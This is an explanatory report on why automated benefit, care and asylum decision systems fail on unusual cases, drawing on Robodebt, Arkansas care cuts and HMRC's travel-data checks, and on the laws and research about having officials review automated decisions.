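# How reliably AI systems handle unusual cases in high-stakes administrative decisions

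## What counts as an unusual case, and how an automated decision is made

Public bodies make very large numbers of decisions about who gets unemployment benefit, who may enter the country, how much home care an older person receives and which claims need closer review. Software now makes some of these decisions on its own and helps officials with many more. It tends to do well on claims that resemble those its builders had in mind or in their records, and worse on the rest. A claim is an unusual case, which engineers call an edge case, if its combination of facts is rare or if the system's builders did not foresee it.

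The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's "legal rights, privileges or interests". The Government of Canada's companion *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing an application for a benefit, ruling on admissibility to Canada and launching an investigation into a person's conduct. The version of the directive in force in 2024 also ranks decisions by their effects on people, from level I (brief and reversible) to level IV (irreversible and perpetual). Levels III and IV, where a mistake is difficult or impossible to undo, are a reasonable working definition of "high-stakes".

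A wrongful refusal is a refusal, cut or penalty imposed on someone who was entitled to a favourable decision. An agency can pay arrears after wrongly refusing a benefit, but the person may go months without the money even if they regain eligibility, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Some errors do more than delay payment. In Michigan, an automated system falsely accused thousands of unemployment recipients of fraud, and some reported fines as high as $100,000, as Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*.

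### Three kinds of system

With coded rules, people explicitly write the conditions for a decision into software. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool uses such rules to set how much government-funded care an older person receives. A trained assessor visits or phones the person and enters details of their health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm then assigns a funding class. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, and the health department insists that it is not machine learning, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Since November 2025, assessors have not been allowed to change the class, even when clinical judgement supports a different one, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*.

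Some agencies automate mainly with coded rules. Services Australia, the country's benefits agency, runs about 600 automated processes, and iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use* reports that around 95% of the agency's automated workflows are rules-based. Its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* states, "We do not use AI to process claims."

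A trained predictor is a statistical model, fitted to past cases, that outputs a score or a category. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, staff should review. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, the department said in an answer that UK Parliament published as *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true because the model selects claims for an accuracy check, which is a separate step that comes before a fraud investigation.

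A language model, trained on large amounts of text, can read a file and write a summary, a recommendation or a whole decision. The UK Home Office has used one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to summarise asylum interviews since April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group. The minister responsible told Parliament that month that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Open Rights Group objects that a tool that writes new text can leave out a fact the caseworker needed.

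That objection shows why deciding and assisting are hard to separate. The Government of Canada counts a summary or score that an officer sees during the process as partial automation, which its directive covers even when the officer makes the final decision. Automatic decisions are a narrower category because they take effect without any person looking at the case.

### The path of a claim

Suppose a warehouse worker quits to care for a father who has had a stroke, then files for unemployment benefits in an American state. According to Martin and colleagues, the adjudicator mainly has to decide whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether they left the job through no fault of their own. Quitting to care for a sick relative can meet the second requirement.

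Software first turns the claim into data. It converts scanned payslips into text, checks the form for blanks and perhaps summarises or translates the attached letters. Everything later depends on this step, though it doesn't look like decision-making. Axios notes that eligible people can lose their place on a programme because of a small discrepancy, such as slightly different income figures on two aid applications. If the form offers one box for "resigned" and no room for the reason, information about the father's stroke may never reach the next stage.

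The system then produces an output, whose form depends on the kind of system. Coded rules compare the worker's earnings with a threshold. A trained predictor might give the claim a fraud score. A language model might read the resignation letter and draft a preliminary decision on whether the worker was at fault. Martin and colleagues rank such uses by their probable influence on the result, from text recognition, through flagging claims and drafting decisions, to full adjudication by machine. They argue that scrutiny should rise with the system's autonomy, and that regulators who treat every use alike will block harmless tools along with dangerous ones.

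The system may instead pass the claim to a person, which is called referral (engineers also say escalation or deferral). The system's coverage is the share of claims it decides itself, so a system that refers 15 of every 100 claims has 85% coverage.

A reviewer is an official who sees the system's output and can change it before it takes effect. An override is a decision that departs from that output. Two tendencies make reviewing harder. One is automation bias, in which people follow a system's output, or stop checking it, despite other evidence that it is wrong. The other is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a target more often when it is rare, which is a problem when the target is an error on an unusual claim. The Australian assessors can change the tool's inputs but cannot override its output, so they are not reviewers in the strict sense.

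The agency then sends the claimant a notice of the decision, ideally with reasons, because a claimant who cannot tell which fact counted against them has little basis for a dispute. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, found that public information did not adequately explain how the care tool turns answers into results.

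The last stage, the appeal, is also being automated. In Nevada, an official called a referee holds an unemployment appeal hearing by video. *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (Route Fifty, 2025) describes a process, developed by the state with Google, in which a language model compares the hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision for the referee to verify. By March 2026 the state was planning to introduce the tool within weeks. Officials said it could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person, though the referee's check would add ten to thirty minutes. In tests on old appeals, the tool had at times cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some of the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers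 are skeptical*. The agency's director said staff had fixed both faults.

### Three things that pass for one

People use "edge case" for at least three situations, and each needs a different remedy. Unemployment claims can illustrate all of them.

Some cases are rare but present in the training data. For example, a large agency will have a few dozen correctly decided claims from people who worked for four employers in three states during one year. Because there are so few of these claims, a model can get them wrong and still fit the training data well overall. Collecting more examples, or giving the existing ones more weight, may help.

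Other cases come from a different population. In 2020 the United States opened emergency unemployment benefits to self-employed people and gig workers, whom the ordinary programme had largely left out. For a predictor trained on employees' claims, a self-employed hairdresser's claim would be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one from a population or process other than the one that produced the training data. Such a claim may be unusual only in relation to the system, since thousands like it may arrive the same week.

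Other unusual cases are ones that legislators did not foresee. For example, a claimant may have taken a job on the understanding that it was remote, then resigned when the employer ordered all staff to an office 800 miles away. If the statute predates remote work, it may leave open whether this person resigned by choice. More data will not settle the question, because past decisions do not contain the answer, so somebody with legal authority has to interpret the law.

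A single claim can belong to all three groups. The first two are hard to separate in systems of coded rules, because these systems have no training data. A case is unusual for such a system if the people who wrote the rules did not provide for its facts. Liao reports that the Australian care tool repeatedly failed to recognise urgency in rapidly deteriorating cases. In June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Doctors know this disease well, although it is rare, and the problem was a gap in the system rather than an unclear point of law.

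### When the caseload changes

Distribution shift is a change between the data behind a system and the data it now meets. Write x for the facts of a claim and y for the correct outcome. The pattern a predictor learns from is the joint probability of the two, which can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, sorts shifts by which of these parts changes.

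**Changed inputs (covariate shift).** P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a car plant closes, and an office used to claims from shop workers receives thousands from engineers with severance packages. The law and the right answer for any given set of facts are the same, but the mix of facts has changed.

**Changed outcome rates (label shift).** P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. In a UK Parliament answer, the British government puts benefit fraud at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in the financial year ending 2022. If we treat those figures as shares of claims, and assume that fraudulent and honest claims each look as they did before, the odds of fraud have fallen to about 0.73 times their earlier level. A claim that a model fitted in 2022 scores at 50% should now score about 42%, so an agency that keeps the old scores will suspect too many honest people.

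In **concept drift**, the link between x and y changes, so P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Axios reports that Medicaid and SNAP, the American programmes for health cover and food aid, adopt stricter work requirements in 2027. A household working the same hours could qualify one year and fail the next. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what a predictor tries to estimate.

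The types of shift are harder to tell apart than to define. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between changed inputs and changed outcome rates subtle. An agency watching only its incoming forms could mistake one for the other, because a drop in fraudulent claims also changes the mix of forms. Both kinds of shift can also happen together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism of the assumption that only one kind occurs, and analyses the two in combination. During the pandemic, American unemployment offices faced new kinds of claimant, new eligibility rules and a very large number of claims at the same time. According to Martin and colleagues, offices that had paid 97% of claims on time fell below 60%, so human institutions cope badly with sudden change too.

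### A million claims

A system's overall accuracy can be high even when it often gets unusual cases wrong. Suppose an agency decides 1,000,000 claims, of which 10,000 are unusual. If its system is right on 98% of the ordinary claims and half of the unusual ones, it is still right on about 97.5% of all claims.

| | Claims | Accuracy | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 98% | 19,800 |
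| Unusual | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 97.5% | 24,800 |

Overall accuracy is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.50, or about 97.5%. That seems good, but 5,000 unusual claimants get a wrong decision. Some of them receive money they should not have, and the others are wrongly refused. Most of the errors still affect ordinary claimants because there are so many of them, but an unusual claimant is 25 times as likely to get a wrong decision.

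Overall accuracy also changes little with how well the system handles this group. It would rise to 98.0% if the system decided all 10,000 unusual claims correctly, and fall to 97.0% if it got every one wrong. An auditor who drew 1,000 decisions at random would expect to find about ten unusual ones.

Targets used in practice have the same weakness. The Nevada Independent reports that Nevada's contract with Google required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. A tool could meet that standard while getting every appeal of one kind wrong, if those appeals made up no more than a tenth of the caseload and it decided all the others correctly.

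This arithmetic does not show that an official would do better. Martin and colleagues report that nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 involved either an incorrect decision by a human or a failure to give proper notice. Any comparison needs error rates for both officials and automated systems, with ordinary and unusual claims counted separately, and agencies seldom have them. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman's investigation of the Australian care tool did not establish how often people received an incorrect outcome.

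### Four answers

One approach is to have an official check every decision before it takes effect. Another is to let the system decide ordinary claims and refer the ones it cannot handle. A more restrictive approach is to automate only decisions governed by fixed rules, where the result follows from the facts without judgement. The last is to rely on the system rather than officials, on the ground that officials also make mistakes and may make more of them.

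The disagreement is partly about values, such as how long ordinary claimants should wait so that unusual ones get a proper hearing. But much of it is about questions that evidence can address. Can a system identify the claims it will get wrong? Do reviewers catch its errors? Do language models decide unusual cases better than officials do? How often does an appeal or audit find a wrong decision after it has been issued?

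## Why coded rules and trained predictors fail on unusual cases

Coded rules and trained predictors tend to fail on unusual cases for different reasons. Coded rules may fail because the people who wrote them left out a fact that matters, or assumed something that is true only of typical people. A trained predictor can fail even when its builders supplied every relevant fact, because the records it was trained on included too few similar cases.

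### Robodebt's average fortnight

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government programme to identify people who had been overpaid benefits. It matched records of past benefit payments against tax returns and cut back human investigation of the differences. When a difference in income went unexplained, Services Australia averaged the person's income by dividing it evenly among the fortnights of a longer period, often the whole financial year.

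Suppose a shop assistant earns 26,000 Australian dollars from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefit from January to June while earning nothing. The financial year starts in July and has 26 fortnights, so averaging the income over the year gives $1,000 for every fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit, in simplified form, pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $200.

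| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | none claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | $200 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,200, and the shop assistant owes none of it. The annual total was right, but the benefit depends on when the income was earned, and averaging removed that information. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight all year, and claimed from January to June without reporting those earnings, would have the same annual total and the same averaged figures but would owe $5,200.

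Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to admit the scheme was unlawful. She had worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit for the other six.

Amato's irregular income was normal among benefit recipients who had any income. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the royal commission into it, reports in an Austaxpolicy article that the share of these recipients whose income stayed stable through the year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their own average by more than $200 a fortnight. Governments had also amended the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. So the averaging rule fitted only a small minority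 of recipients with earnings and was unsound for nearly all the others.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). A royal commission later found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, as summarized in the overview in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), from the financial regulator APRA.

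### Facts that the form cannot hold

In Robodebt the agency used a poor substitute for a fact it could have obtained, but sometimes the form has no suitable place for a relevant fact. Arkansas pays for home carers so that disabled people can stay in their own homes. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes one recipient, Tammy Dobbs, whose cerebral palsy left her in a wheelchair with stiffened hands. She needed help to get out of bed, use the bathroom and bathe.

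Before 2016, a nurse in Arkansas visited each applicant and decided how many hours of care they should get. The state then brought in a tool that calculated the hours from a survey about people's abilities and health problems (The Markup, 2020). Many people immediately lost a large part of their care, in several cases by mistake. During a lawsuit brought by Legal Aid of Arkansas, advocates discovered that the vendor had accidentally left something out when it set up the tool.

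A survey like this can mislead even if the vendor sets it up perfectly. Suppose one question is whether the person has any foot problems. If a man's feet have been amputated, an assessor could truthfully answer no. The algorithm would then receive the same answer as for someone with two healthy feet, and might give the man fewer hours than someone with an ulcer on one toe. A nurse deciding the hours in person would notice the absurdity.

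If two people need different amounts of care but their forms produce identical records, no rule based on those records can assign the right amount to both. A trained predictor that uses the same records has the same limit.

### Journeys that left no record

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had problems in 2025 because it relied on incomplete records. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally must live in the UK. To find parents who had moved away, it gave claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with airline data and returned the details of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

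*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, explains how a family that had never left the UK could easily look as if it had. The rollout used data only on flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the Irish land border had no recorded return. The data also included passengers who had booked but never boarded. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, one woman stayed behind because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. In all these cases, HMRC took the lack of a recorded return as a sign that the person was still abroad.

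HMRC knew that the travel data could not establish residence. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 13% of the matches they investigated. HMRC dropped this check in the full rollout because it had only temporary staff available and thought the work too complicated for them. The rollout also searched back five years instead of one, which nobody had planned. As a result, HMRC was more likely to question parents about an absence that had ended before their child was born.

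HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and says that staff, not software, made each decision. By April 2026 it had found 9,010 claimants (38%) ineligible and cleared 14,156 (59%), either after an enquiry or through a late payroll check, with 628 cases still open. The Detail reported a much lower count of 1,019 ineligible claimants by the end of December, but HMRC took longer to confirm ineligible claims than eligible ones. The 59% may also be somewhat too high, since HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof.

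The travel data were still useful on average. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, and 61% of enquiries in the pilot found an ineligible claim, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. But the average result revealed little about how reliable the data were for particular routes. About 800 of the claimants in the rollout lived in Northern Ireland. If the pilot had the same proportion, only about 120 of its 3,656 enquiries involved people living there, too few to affect the overall result much.

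People chose the averaging formula, the survey calculation and the 12-week test, and none of the three was learned from past decisions. The cases are still relevant to trained predictors, which depend on the same kinds of forms and records. For example, a predictor trained on HMRC's flight data would also have had no record of the ferry home.

Coded rules have an advantage over trained predictors because people can often correct a fault directly once they notice it. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it added ferry and rail data and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. Trained predictors are harder to correct this way because they seldom have a single faulty line that an engineer can rewrite.

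When an input is missing, engineers often fill the gap with its average value in the training data, much as Robodebt relied on averages. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect by removing inputs from trained models and substituting the average, or the most common category. On yes-or-no tasks, LightGBM, a widely used predictor built from decision trees, lost 6.5% of its accuracy with a fifth of the inputs missing and 19% with two-fifths missing. Losses were larger when the missing inputs were more strongly correlated with the outcome. The experiment removed the same inputs from every case, so it doesn't show what happens to one claimant with a gap in an otherwise complete file.

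### Why a rare group hardly affects training

Training a predictor usually means choosing the version with the smallest average error on past cases. Write x for the facts of a case, y for the correct outcome and f(x) for the model's prediction. With n past cases, training minimises

average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. If 1% of the cases belong to some unusual group, the same average is

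0.99 × (average loss on ordinary cases) + 0.01 × (average loss on unusual cases)

One common penalty, log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome. Suppose 1% of claimants are unusual and the model gives the correct outcome a probability of 50% for each of them, which is no better than tossing a coin. Its loss on that group is 0.693. Raising the probability to 90% would cut the group's loss to 0.105, a large improvement for those claimants, but would lower the overall average by only 0.01 × 0.588, or about 0.006. Cutting the loss on ordinary cases from 0.200 to 0.194, a change no ordinary claimant would notice, would lower the average by slightly more.

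A sufficiently flexible model can improve its predictions for both the rare group and everyone else, so the rare group's small weight doesn't by itself make the model fail on it. The risk arises when improving predictions for one group comes at the expense of the other. Builders often create this trade-off on purpose by penalising complexity, so that models don't memorise chance patterns in the records. The model then keeps a special pattern for 1% of claimants only if the pattern lowers the average loss by more than the penalty it adds.

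Rare groups also provide little information. In a set of 20,000 past claims, a group that makes up 1% accounts for 200. If about half of those 200 claims qualified, the estimated rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for a similar estimate from the other 19,800. Dividing the 200 claims by occupation or family situation increases the margin further.

Builders can give unusual cases more weight when they train a predictor. If 200 of 20,000 training claims are unusual, counting each of them ten times raises their share of the total from 1% to about 9%. But the builders have to know in advance which claims are unusual, and repeating the same 200 adds no new information about unusual claims.

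Giving a kind of case extra weight in training has no effect if the data contain no such cases. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) expresses the expected training loss as a sum in which each combination of facts x is weighted by π(x), the probability that such a case enters the sample. Where π(x) is zero, the prediction for x does not affect the loss, so it depends on the kind of formula the builders chose and on how that formula was fitted to other cases.

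### High confidence far from the data

Logistic regression, one of the simplest predictors, makes the problem easy to see. It combines the facts of a case into a score z, then converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an agency uses this formula to estimate the probability that a claimant has an undeclared job. The only input, x, is the claimant's monthly unexplained bank deposits in hundreds of pounds. Training gives z = −3 + 0.5x, and every past claimant had deposits of £1,000 or less. The agency also fits a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups with yes-or-no tests and outputs the average outcome among past cases in the same group. Its tests divide claimants at £300 and £700.

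| Unexplained deposits | z | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | −3 | 4.7% | 10% |
| £600 | 0 | 50% | 39% |
| £1,000 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
| £4,000 | 17 | 99.999996% | 77% |

Now a claimant receives £4,000 that neighbours have collected for a funeral. No past case had deposits close to that size, yet the logistic model gives a probability of almost 100% that this person has an undeclared job. Every extra £100 adds 0.5 to z, whether or not the agency has seen such a claim before, so the probability approaches 100% as deposits rise further above those in past cases. If the agency referred claims to staff only when the model's confidence was low, it would not refer this one.

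The decision tree gives 77%, the value for its highest deposit range, for a deposit of £4,000 or £40,000. This is less extreme but no better supported, because the figure comes from people with deposits between £700 and £1,000. Neither output indicates that the claim is outside the range of the model's training data.

Tree-based models can lose more accuracy than smooth models on cases unlike their training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared LightGBM, a tree-based model, with a model that fits smooth curves called splines. They cut connected regions out of existing datasets, trained both models on what remained, and tested them on the missing regions. The spline model lost less accuracy on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison.

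On average, R² (the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for) fell by 0.25 less for the spline model than for the tree model, though two datasets account for about 60% of that difference. The comparison also left out 13 of the 40 datasets tested because, in the missing regions, neither model did better than guessing the average for everyone. That failure rate doesn't show how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because an algorithm had searched for regions that would be hard to predict. The regions were also gaps within the range of the data, whereas the £4,000 deposit is outside it. Still, the spline model did better than the tree model on most of these datasets, and both kinds of model could fail badly.

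### Models that agree on every test

Sometimes several models do equally well on the test data but give different answers on cases the test data don't include. Engineers call this underspecification, because the data don't determine which model is right.

An agency's records of unemployment claims might contain no part-time workers except full-time students, whom the law bars from benefits. One model trained on these records might learn to refuse part-time workers, and another might learn to refuse students. Testers normally hold back a random part of the same records, so both models would get the same score. Suppose a 58-year-old who worked 15 hours a week while caring for her husband then loses her job. She isn't a student and she qualifies for benefits, but only the model that learned to refuse students would approve her claim.

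Another million test cases from the same source would not reveal how these models differ. A benefits lawyer could reveal the difference with one invented claim from a part-time worker who isn't studying, but only if someone thinks to test that combination. Otherwise, the agency's choice of model may depend on chance differences in how the models were trained.

Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a more complex function matches the right one wherever there are data but differs elsewhere. They assume that model selection methods will avoid the more complex function. That is reasonable if the more complex function is a curve with needless wiggles, but it doesn't help in the unemployment example, where the two models each rely on one fact and are equally complex.

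### When none of the categories fits

Many predictors sort cases into a fixed list of categories. Consider an asylum office that uses software to estimate which of four dialects an applicant speaks, as evidence of where the person comes from. The software gives each dialect a score, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a dialect = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all four dialects)

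Scores of 2, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 become shares of about 69%, 15%, 9% and 6%. If the applicant speaks a fifth dialect that was missing from the training data, all four scores might be 5 points lower because none of the dialects matches well. The shares would stay exactly the same, because lowering every score by 5 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−5), which cancels out.

The official would still read "69%". That figure only compares the four known dialects with one another and doesn't show whether the applicant speaks any of them. The result could look like evidence that the applicant lied about their origins, even if they told the truth.

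Builders can add a "none of these" category, but they need recordings to train it, and they cannot collect them for every dialect they failed to consider.

### How much accuracy predictors lose

The TableShift benchmark contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks with real differences between the people in the training data and those in the test data. Predictors that did better on people like those in the training data generally did better on the different group too.

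*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine newer models on three of those tasks. A tabular foundation model has already been trained on a large collection of real or artificial tables, so an agency could give it a table of past cases and get predictions for new ones without training it again.

| Task | What differs in the shifted group | Past cases supplied | Shifted test cases |
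|---|---|---|---|
| Will a borrower repay a home equity loan? | Share of borrowers who repay | 2,220 | 6,914 |
| Does a child have a high blood lead level? | Household poverty level | 11,807 | 11,466 |
| Will a person vote in a US presidential election? | Region (the South) | 37,548 | 23,103 |

The study scored the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child with a high lead level than to a randomly chosen child without one, counting a tie as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always puts the two in the right order gets 1.

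AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 from the familiar group to the shifted one. A fall of 0.060 means the model puts six more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. The largest losses were on the lead task and the smallest on voting, although two of the nine models needed too much computing power to run on the voting data. A drop seems to be usual but not universal. Loza and colleagues conclude that every model got worse under every shift, but their comparison of training methods includes a few models that did marginally better on shifted data.

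These results are fairly encouraging for using such models on a changing population. The drops are modest, and the models that scored highest on familiar data still tended to score highest on shifted data. An agency that picks the more accurate model will therefore often get the better one for new claimants too. But none of the training methods eliminated the drops.

The same figures are a poor guide to how a model handles a single unusual case. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.84 across a shifted group, and then 1% of the people with each outcome become so unusual that the model puts every pair containing one of them in the wrong order. About 2% of random pairs contain such a person, so AUC falls to about 0.823. Even the worst possible performance on these people would therefore reduce AUC by only 0.017, less than a third of the largest drop in the study.

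AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a fraud model's scores all rose by the same amount, its AUC would stay the same, but a larger number of honest claimants would cross the threshold for an investigation.

Most people in a shifted group, such as voters in Georgia, are not unusual as individuals either. To learn how a predictor treats someone like the parent who never boarded the plane, testers would need enough similar cases to score them separately, but the three tasks group people only by region, poverty level and outcome.

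## The argument over having an official check every decision

Coded rules and trained predictors can both get an unusual case wrong with no sign of the error. One answer is to have an official check every decision before it takes effect, so that nobody has to identify the unusual cases beforehand. Critics of this policy mostly agree that the systems fail, but they doubt that the official will notice.

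### What an official can add

An official can find facts that the system lacks. HMRC's flight data couldn't show that the woman whose child had a seizure at the departure gate hadn't flown, but an official could have phoned her and asked.

Other claims would still require judgement if every fact were known, like that of the remote worker whose employer ordered all staff to an office 800 miles away. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, sets out this argument with some sympathy before criticising the policies that rest on it. Officials have to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. These aims conflict, and nobody can write a rule that balances them in every situation. An algorithm applies its rule anyway, whereas an official can recognise a case that the rule's writers did not foresee.

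Lawyers who favour review also cite empathy and accountability. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give the example of a teacher who asks why a student keeps failing and learns that the student looks after siblings at home. The teacher can then extend deadlines, whereas a rigid standard would only penalise the student. They call this empathy, though the teacher's response depends largely on having asked the question.

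Supporters of checking every decision argue that a person should be accountable for each one, because software cannot compensate a victim or be deterred by the prospect of having to. The point about compensation is fairly weak, because people can sue an agency whether or not anyone reviewed their case. The Robodebt class action, for example, was against the Australian government, not its clerks. The point about incentives is more convincing, since an official who may have to defend a refusal has a reason to read the file.

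### How the law relies on review

With several exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Because of the word "solely", an agency could try to avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". European data protection authorities addressed this in 2018 guidance. As Corrêa and colleagues summarise it, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and their involvement must be more than a "token gesture".

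The EU's Court of Justice went further in its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores, and lenders decided on loans. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Corrêa and colleagues take the ruling to mean that a person's involvement must be significant and capable of influencing the outcome. By the same logic, a benefit agency's fraud score could count as the decision even when an official signs the letter.

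Regulators enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for unlawful automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber said it would appeal, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber isn't a public body, but benefit agencies also suspend people's income on suspicion of fraud.

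The EU's AI Act classes many systems for deciding benefits and asylum claims as high-risk, and its Article 14 requires suppliers to build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

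People can know about automation bias and still defer to the system. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also object that the Act concentrates on suppliers and deals poorly with how design and context cause the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen but cannot stop an agency from giving each reviewer 80 files a day.

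These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The earlier date covers uses such as benefits and asylum.

Britain has moved away from requiring review in advance. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 in UK law and defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". One safeguard is that people can ask for a human to reconsider the decision afterwards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this "human intervention"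 and distinguishes it from involvement in the original decision in ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*

An agency that wants to avoid these rules has to show that its reviewers are more than decoration. According to the draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
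- have discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data.

An official must review every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. Separate audit advice in the ICO's *Human review* also recommends manageable caseloads, enough time for each task, and a log of overrides with the reason for each.

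The ICO does not count software as making a decision if it merely applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. This exclusion makes sense for payment cards, but people also set Robodebt's averaging formula in advance, and it is unclear how complicated a rule has to be before the guidance covers it.

Organisations don't yet apply the standard of meaningful human involvement consistently either. A draft impact assessment from May cites evidence of "inconsistent implementation" (ICO, 2026).

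### Green's case against relying on review

Green collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. The policies take three approaches to oversight, and Green thinks all of them fail.

| What the policy relies on | Documents | Green's main objection |
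|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A nominal human role can satisfy the wording |
| Officials' discretion to depart from the output | 14 | People tend to override the system at the wrong times |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely help |

Many of the laws that restrict solely automated decisions also let people request a human review afterwards. Green objects that this puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know the right exists. Officials already have discretion in most of the settings that cause public outcry, including courts and child welfare. Green reads the research as finding that they mostly use it badly, following wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. Green cites one exception, in which staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode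 many of its errors.

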